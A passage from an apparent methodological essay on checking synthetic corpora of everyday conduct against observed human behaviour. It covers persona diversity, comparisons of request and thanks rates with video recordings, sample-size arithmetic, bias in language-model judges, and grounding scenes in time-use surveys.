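The evidence that personas make generated text more varied is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts as 100 different people. The personas made the wording somewhat more varied, but "a PR manager" worked as well as a detailed description of the same manager. With Llama, limiting answers to the length of human-written ones reduced repetition more than the personas did. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reports higher creativity scores when the personas are deliberately far apart instead of random. Kambhatla and colleagues used personas written by a model. Personas that people write about themselves could contain details a model wouldn't produce, but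 this experiment doesn't test that.

Base models produce more varied text than aligned models, but much more of it is unusable. *BARE* (Gonzalez and Zaharia, 2025) describes a compromise: a base model writes a draft and an aligned model improves it. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained on the result scored about twice as high as one trained on an aligned model's examples alone. *Think Less, Label Better* (2025) tried a similar combination for questions about telecoms faults. The base model alone produced usable examples 3.4 percent of the time, the aligned model 76.9 percent and the combination 33.6 percent. For everyday scenes, the aligned model might also edit out the roughness that made the draft valuable.

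Deduplication takes little compute and is worth doing, but it mostly catches repeated wording. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), 86 percent of 530,400 generated sentences were unique, and the share fell as the batch grew. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a stricter filter that discarded examples a simple word-counting program could classify, reducing a million examples to 870,000 in each language. Neither method would detect that two differently worded stories about queues have the same plot.

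Filtering out near-duplicates can also raise the violation rate. Scenes in which people keep a norm are probably more alike than scenes in which someone breaks one, so the filter will remove a larger share of them. If it removed half of the scenes where the norm is kept and none of the others, a violation rate of 21 percent would rise to about 35 percent. A builder can preserve the original rate by filtering the two groups separately and removing the same share of each, or by restoring the balance afterwards.

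### Ordinary life repeats itself too

One could object, with some justification, that queues really are much alike and that a varied corpus would misrepresent everyday life. *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines* (2026) used data from phones and similar devices to follow 1,086 people for a combined 153,000 days. About eight types of day covered most of what they did, and each person's two most common types made up more than half of their days.

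But the repetition was mostly within each person's life. People's mix of routines, and the order in which their types of day occurred, varied much more between people than within one person over time. The devices recorded only sleep, movement and screen use, so two days of the same type could still contain very different encounters. A generator tends instead to repeat itself across people, giving the same morning to characters who have nothing in common, and it seldom sends one character back to the same counter every week.

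Generated stories also exaggerate whatever is common. Léo is the most popular boy's name in the French birth register that Mozo Quesada and colleagues consulted, so a Leo in a French story is realistic, but Leo accounted for 16.6 percent of the characters in the French stories and 0.7 percent of French births. A corpus builder should therefore consider how often a detail recurs in life. For example, nearly everyone in the corpus should join the queue at the back, and some of them should do so every month at the same pharmacy, where the pharmacist knows their name but the other customers do not.

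## Checking synthetic conduct against observed behaviour

Suppose a corpus contains an invented scene in which a woman at the stove asks her flatmate for the salt, he says "Of course, here you go", and she thanks him. Someone checking the corpus could ask four questions about the scene.

| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Plausibility: could this happen? | a reader |
| Norm: do people there think one should pass the salt when asked? | a reader who knows the place |
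| Rate: how often do people pass it, and how often do they say thanks? | counts of observed events |
| Course: what do people say and do at each step? | recordings of such events |

The exchange is plausible and gets the norm right, but recordings of people at home suggest that it is unusual, because even English speakers seldom thank each other for such things. One such scene does no harm, but a corpus in which every request went this way would misrepresent how people talk in kitchens, and a reader who approved the scenes one at a time would never notice.

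### Readers like tidy dialogue

Most builders check only whether the text is plausible and gets the norm right, since a few readers can do both. For NormDial, Li and colleagues had people rate dialogues on a five-point scale. They compared ChatGPT's dialogues with 20 dialogues per language written by native speakers for the test, and with transcripts of Chinese television shows, vlogs and other online videos.

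| | Natural | Coherent | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 4.41 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Native speakers, English | 4.15 | 4.20 | 3.95 |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.66 |
| Native speakers, Chinese | 4.50 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| Video transcripts, Chinese | 3.69 | 3.28 | 2.53 |

ChatGPT's English dialogues seemed more natural to raters than the human-written ones, but its Chinese dialogues seemed less natural. Raters also judged that 92.5 percent of the Chinese dialogues and 86.5 percent of the English ones were about the norm they were meant to show. These ratings don't measure how often people follow a norm, because raters scored each dialogue separately. A corpus in which everyone broke the norm could score as well as one in which everyone followed it.

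The video transcripts are the closest in the table to real conversation, although some of the speech in them was probably scripted. Raters found them the least coherent and by far the dullest. A dataset builder who kept only the highest-rated scenes might therefore discard the ones most like real conversation.

*PingPong* (2026) reports that in most of the languages it tested, raters found people's group chats more natural than GPT-4o's chats on the same topics. In the human chats, a few people did most of the talking, replied to messages from several turns back and sent two or three messages in a row. GPT-4o's characters took orderly turns of similar length.

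Individual synthetic conversations can also be believable even when the corpus as a whole has too much or too little of some behaviour. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared bullying conversations generated by three models with conversations that teenagers had role-played. All three models kept the broad structure, including the bullies' power over their victims. But GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, Grok 2 exaggerated the aggression, and Llama 3.3, which came closest overall, blurred the differences between roles. The teenagers worked from set scenarios and assigned parts, so the study compared the models' output with acting rather than with observed bullying.

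### A small request every two minutes

The 21 percent figure for unmet requests in the rebalancing arithmetic comes from video of everyday life. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023), Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues analysed about 41 hours of recordings from eight cultures on five continents. The 363 people recorded were cooking, eating, doing housework or talking with family, friends and neighbours. On average, someone signalled a need for immediate help, in words or by gesture, every 2 minutes and 17 seconds.

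Rossi and colleagues compared three outcomes, which covered 950 of the 1,100 requests. People met 752 of these (79 percent), refused 90 (just under 10 percent) and ignored 108 (11 percent). People who refused gave a reason in 67 of the 90 cases (74 percent) and said "no" or its equivalent in only 16. Another 64 requests ended in some other way, such as when the recipient passed the job to somebody else. Including these, the share of requests met would be between 74 and 80 percent, depending on how many of them counted as met.

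These counts show that the result depends heavily on a simplification, which was to treat every unmet request as a broken norm. Rossi and colleagues describe giving a reason for not complying as a shared norm itself, so a person who says "I'm busy" has arguably done what others expect. Some of the people who ignored a request may not have heard it.

| What counts as breaking the norm | Requests | Violation rate |
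|---|---|---|
| Not meeting the request | 198 of 950 | 21% |
| Ignoring it, or refusing without a reason | 131 of 950 | 14% |
| Refusing without a reason | 23 of 950 | 2% |

Any of these could be the target in the mixture formula, as long as the builder applies the same definition to existing text and to the generator's scenes.

The benchmark also covers a narrow population. Rossi and colleagues excluded children and institutional interactions, such as cafeteria service, and recorded only people who knew one another. The 21 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to requests between strangers, such as asking someone at a station to hold a bag.

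### Thanks are rare at home

*Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (Floyd, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), from the same research group, found expressions of gratitude after 51 of 928 fulfilled requests (5.5 percent), even counting a nod, "good job" or "sweet". English speakers had the highest rate, 18 of 124 (14.5 percent). Speakers of Cha'palaa, an Ecuadorian language with no conventional phrase for "thank you", expressed none after 96 fulfilled requests.

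Those 928 met requests were 88 percent of the 1,057 that people either met or refused. The later study's figure is 79 percent, from what seems to be largely the same footage. The later study included ignored requests and looked at how each episode ended after any repetition, whereas the gratitude study coded every attempt separately and left out the ignored ones. Anyone who compares a generator's output with one of these figures has to count requests the way that study did.

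The flatmate's "Of course, here you go" is also less typical than it looks. In most of the eight languages, people usually complied with requests without speaking, though English and Italian speakers said something like "sure" more often than the rest. A dialogue-only corpus can't show silent compliance, so its characters have to express it in words.

Nobody appears to have counted how often characters thank each other in generated scenes of home life. The closest evidence comes from models that simulate users of AI agents. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), politeness markers such as "please", "thank you" and apologies appear in 39.2 percent of simulated users' turns and 19.9 percent of real users' turns. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a politeness rate of 0.50 for an ordinary simulator and 0.15 for people. Talking to an agent is different from talking to a flatmate, so these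 figures are only a guide to what to look for in scenes of home life.

The missing test would be easy to run. A builder could ask a generator for scenes of English-speaking families and flatmates cooking or eating, without mentioning manners, and collect 124 requests that are granted. If the scenes matched the recordings, about 18 of those requests would end in thanks. If the characters gave thanks twice as often as real people, the number would be around 36, too large a difference to attribute to chance. NormDial would be unsuitable for this test because thanking is one of the ten kinds of norm it is designed to show. Scenes like Dana's at the pharmacy counter would also be unsuitable, because thanks seem to be more common between customers and staff.

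### Comparing generated scenes with recordings

The same approach works for other kinds of conduct.

1. Choose an event whose occasions one can count whether or not anyone keeps the norm. Requests are convenient because the request itself marks the occasion.
2. Fix the population, meaning whose conduct it is, where, and during what activities.
3. Generate scenes for that population without mentioning the event in the prompt.
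4. Have the same coders apply one scheme to the recorded and the generated scenes.
5. Compare the overall rates, and then the rates under particular conditions.

The activities in a scene affect how often a norm comes up. Rossi and colleagues found a request about every 1.7 minutes when people were doing a task together and every 7.7 minutes when they were only talking. Synthetic text could contain too few requests because its families talk through every meal and never do any kitchen work. If the prompt asks for a scene with a request in it, the builder has already decided how often requests occur and can test only how people respond.

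*A coding scheme for recruitment sequences in interaction*, by Floyd, Rossi and Enfield, sets out the group's rules for coding awkward cases. If a woman looks around for her missing plate and somebody fetches it, that counts as a request that was met. If somebody passes mayonnaise to a woman who is already eating her hamburger, it doesn't, because she didn't need it. Without this rule, a generator would score higher on met requests just because its characters keep offering each other things.

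The scheme also includes a warning that a transcript is often too little to code from. This is a problem here because a generated scene is only text. One workaround is to reduce both sources to the brief notes the scheme prescribes, such as "points at salt", and have the coders work from those without knowing which source each note came from. The coders would lose tone of voice, but equally for both sources.

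Even trained people find it difficult to classify responses. When seven of the researchers recoded a sample of English cases, agreement on the type of response was only 65.9 percent. The group then narrowed the instructions and recoded that category from scratch.

Synthetic behaviour can match the average rate observed in people but vary differently across individuals. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes PPol, a method for writing more realistic personas for simulated users. With PPol, the average politeness rate was 0.14, almost the same as people's 0.15, but the two distributions overlapped by only 69 percent. Across 19 features of behaviour, the average overlap was 79 percent with PPol and 56 percent without it.

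*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a similar failure after checking simulated customers against real purchases. The simulators failed to show particular customers losing interest when the real ones did. Making every character a little ruder would fix the average but not this error. For small requests, the corresponding check is whether refusals come from people who are busy or annoyed, or are scattered at random.

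To check the course of an exchange, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) labels each turn by its function, counts sequences of one, two and three turns, and compares them with those in human dialogues. For every model, longer sequences differed more from the human ones. Instruction-trained versions mostly did worse than their base models, which fits the earlier evidence from repeated games.

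Other comparisons point to specific faults in generated conversations. Tantucci and Sparvoli (2025) gave ChatGPT details about the speakers in phone calls between Chinese family members, had it reproduce the calls, and compared the results with recorded calls. ChatGPT wrote stereotypical conversations with few of the unconventional remarks found in real ones. According to an account in Stuff (2025), apparently of the same research, ChatGPT also acknowledged what the other speaker had said even more than people do. In *CounselTraj* (2026), the clients in synthetic counselling sessions are too cooperative and give too few short replies.

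*CounselTraj* also reports that one supposedly human dataset looked much like the synthetic ones, possibly because a language model had rewritten the clients' words to protect their privacy. If so, a builder who used that dataset as the human benchmark would be comparing one model's output with another's.

The comparison can also become circular if a program sets the outcomes. If the program makes 21 in every 100 requests fail, finding a 21 percent failure rate in the corpus shows only that the program ran properly. The builder learns more by checking things the program didn't set, such as how often characters give a reason, and by comparing the corpus with recordings that weren't used to choose the rates.

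### How many events it takes

The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* independent events is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). With 1,000 requests, of which people met 79 percent, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. That is small enough to show that a generator whose characters meet 90 percent of requests overstates how often people comply.

Estimating conditional rates leaves few events in each subgroup. Suppose a builder wants a separate rate for each combination of eight cultures, relatives or others, and five kinds of request. That makes 80 subgroups with 12 or 13 events each, and the standard error in each is between 11 and 12 percentage points. If a subgroup's observed rate were 79 percent, its true rate could plausibly be anything from about 56 percent to nearly 100. Generating more scenes wouldn't help, because there are too few recorded events.

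Getting each subgroup's standard error down to 3 points would take about 184 events per subgroup, or about 14,700 in all. At one request every 2 minutes and 17 seconds, that would require about 560 hours of video, compared with the 41 that Rossi and colleagues analysed. A more realistic plan is to choose two or three conditions in advance and accept that the rest will go unchecked.

Even those figures are optimistic, because requests in the same kitchen on the same evening aren't independent. The 950 requests came from 112 recordings, about 8.5 per recording. If requests within a recording had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the formula for similar stories would give an effective sample size of about 540, and the standard error would rise from 1.3 to 1.7 points. The group stopped at 15 cases per recording so that no busy meal would dominate.

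A finding of "no difference" is also weaker when the sample is small. Rossi and colleagues found that relatives met requests no more often than other people did, but that comparison used 856 requests. If about half of them involved relatives, it could easily have missed a gap of 4 or 5 percentage points.

Norms that people rarely break are even harder to check. If one person in 200 pushes into a queue, an observer who watches 1,000 people arrive will see about five do it, and the standard error of the estimated rate will be nearly half the rate. That sample is too small to distinguish a generator with the right rate from one whose rate is 50 percent too high.

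### When a model does the coding

Coding hundreds of hours of material by hand is tedious, so a builder will be tempted to use a language model instead. The model's mistakes may not be random, because it was trained on much the same text as the generator and has probably learned similar patterns of what is usual. If the generator adds thanks to every favour, the judge model may rate a scene without thanks as unrealistic, and a high realism score would then show only that the two models share a bias.

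A judge can also make different mistakes on recorded and generated scenes. Suppose it codes 1,000 requests from each source, 21 percent of the requests in each are unmet, and it is right 90 percent of the time on both. For the recordings, it works from a transcript of the words, and all 100 of its mistakes are cases where someone silently passed the salt and it coded the request as ignored. For the generated scenes, all 100 are refusals so polite that it coded them as help. It will report 31 percent unmet for the recordings and 11 percent for the generated scenes, a 20-point gap even though the true rates are equal. This example is extreme, but *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* cites a statistical analysis in which correlated errors bias later estimates by about 30 percent, even with a model that is right 90 percent of the time.

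People can correct for this by coding a random sample from each source themselves. Let *s* be the share of truly unmet requests that the judge marks as unmet, and *f* the share of met requests that it wrongly marks as unmet. If the judge reports a rate *q*, the true rate is

*v* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For the recordings, *s* is 1 and *f* is 100 / 790, so the reported 31 percent becomes 21 percent. For the generated scenes, *s* is 110 / 210 and *f* is 0, so the reported 11 percent also becomes 21 percent. The correction works only with separate values of *s* and *f* for each source, because pooling the two samples would hide the differences in *s* and *f* that made the reported percentages differ.

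In Kazemi and colleagues' data, experts labelled the kinds of bullying in the teenagers' conversations, while GPT-4o labelled all the generated ones, including those written by an earlier version of GPT-4o. Some of the apparent differences in the kinds of bullying may therefore come from the labelling. Using a judge from another developer would help if it made different mistakes, but models from different companies already share a tendency to write about lighthouses, so they may also share a bias toward good manners.

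### Drawing the facts from surveys

A builder can also use measured data before writing anything. *Grounding* means drawing the facts of a synthetic scene from that data instead of from the generator. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) tested grounding on simulated residents of Philadelphia. A language model decided what each resident did through the day. In the grounded version, the model received a typical schedule for each resident, built from the American Time Use Survey, and instructions to follow it unless circumstances gave a reason not to.

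| | Without survey data | With survey data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real routines, normal day | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with real routines, heatwave | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Size of the change in a heatwave (real change = 100%) | 21% | 46% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xia and colleagues scored the simulated residents against the same routines the residents had been given. The test measured whether they kept to those routines. The ungrounded version was also a weak baseline, since its employed residents did almost no work and spent much of the day on needs such as eating and sleeping.

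The heatwave test is much better evidence because it used a survey of 603 people during a heatwave in July 2024, and nothing from that survey went into the simulation. Grounding still helped a lot. But many people keep roughly to their usual schedule in hot weather, so the time-use data might have done nearly as well without any language model, and Xia and colleagues didn't test that. The grounded residents changed their habits only 46 percent as much as real people did, and that figure compares only the amount of change, so a shift towards the wrong activity would count towards it.

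*GenWorld* (Li, Lan et al., 2026) divides the work more strictly. It simulates the 196,608 residents of a Japanese city. A language model scores possible activities and orders of activities 10 to 30 times for each type of person. The software turns the average scores into probabilities and uses them to pick each resident's activities at random. Japan's national time-use survey then supplies each activity's starting time and duration.

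GenWorld uses the starting times in the survey to set the chance that a simulated person begins an activity. If it used the share of people doing the activity instead, long activities would begin far too often. At three in the afternoon, for example, a large share of people are at work, but very few are starting work.

Its checks found errors that a reader could miss in a plausible day. The average synthetic commute was 10.8 kilometres, compared with an estimated 7.5 from phone records, and very short commutes were too rare. The phone records are themselves an uncertain standard, because the company that released them doesn't name the area and the researchers had to match its coastline to their map by hand.

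A story builder could borrow this arrangement and use survey data to set Dana's job, the hour of her errand and how long it takes. But in GenWorld the activities themselves come from the model, which is a weakness if models leave too little of the day for errands, as Qi and colleagues found. On a simulated weekday, GenWorld's residents spent only 2.1 percent of their time, about half an hour, on "maintenance", which presumably includes shopping. A corpus of everyday conduct should take its activities from survey data as well.

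A time-use survey may record 20 minutes of shopping, but not how Dana behaves at the pharmacy, such as whether she waits her turn. Unless somebody has observed that separately, the generator will make it up, and the accurate details around it may make the invention more convincing.

### What no camera or survey records

Much norm-following happens when nobody is watching. A man alone in an office kitchen may wipe up the coffee he spilled, and a shopper may put an unwanted tin back on the right shelf. Asking people about such acts produces the same flattering self-reports that weaken the surveys of moral acts. Physical traces sometimes help. For example, a shop can compare its stock with its sales to learn how much went unpaid for, though not who took it or why.

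Watching people may also change what they do. Rossi and colleagues say that the people they filmed were largely unbothered by the camera, with the researcher usually out of the room, and showed no sign of behaving differently. That claim is believable for passing a knife, but would be much less so for handwashing or littering, where people know what an observer hopes to see. Nobody can record what happens in the same kitchen when it is unobserved, so a builder should treat the size of the effect as unknown.

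For most norms, there are no counts of how often people follow them. Someone could record how often colleagues return a borrowed charger, but apparently nobody has. For small requests, data from eight cultures are a good start, and the differences were mostly small. But speakers of Murrinhpatha, in northern Australia, ignored requests significantly more often than the average for all eight, possibly as an accepted way of handling persistent demands. A dataset builder who applied the average there could label an accepted custom as rude. GenWorld depends on Japanese census and survey data, and many countries have nothing equivalent.

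Recordings also have gaps. The Murrinhpatha videos are mostly from outdoors, because houses there are often overcrowded and people prefer to spend their time outside. Many of the English ones come from around a university. The researchers also favoured stretches with clear sound and picture, which helps with coding but may leave out the noisy rooms where people fail to hear a request. The true share of ignored requests could therefore be higher than 11 percent. The recordings also leave out children, and a builder can't safely use a model to generate the missing conversations. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) reports that generated talk between children and adults has overlong, complicated sentences and speakers who match each other's language too closely.

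Omissions are hardest to find when the generator and the coding scheme share them. A count of requests leaves out the flatmate who gets the salt himself because the cook looks tired, and the one who has learned not to ask. If the generated scenes also lack such people, every rate can match the observed one and the comparison will not reveal the omission. Someone with experience of the setting is more likely to notice it. A cleaner who has worked nights in a hospital, for example, could read fifty scenes set there and identify things that happen on real shifts but never in the scenes.
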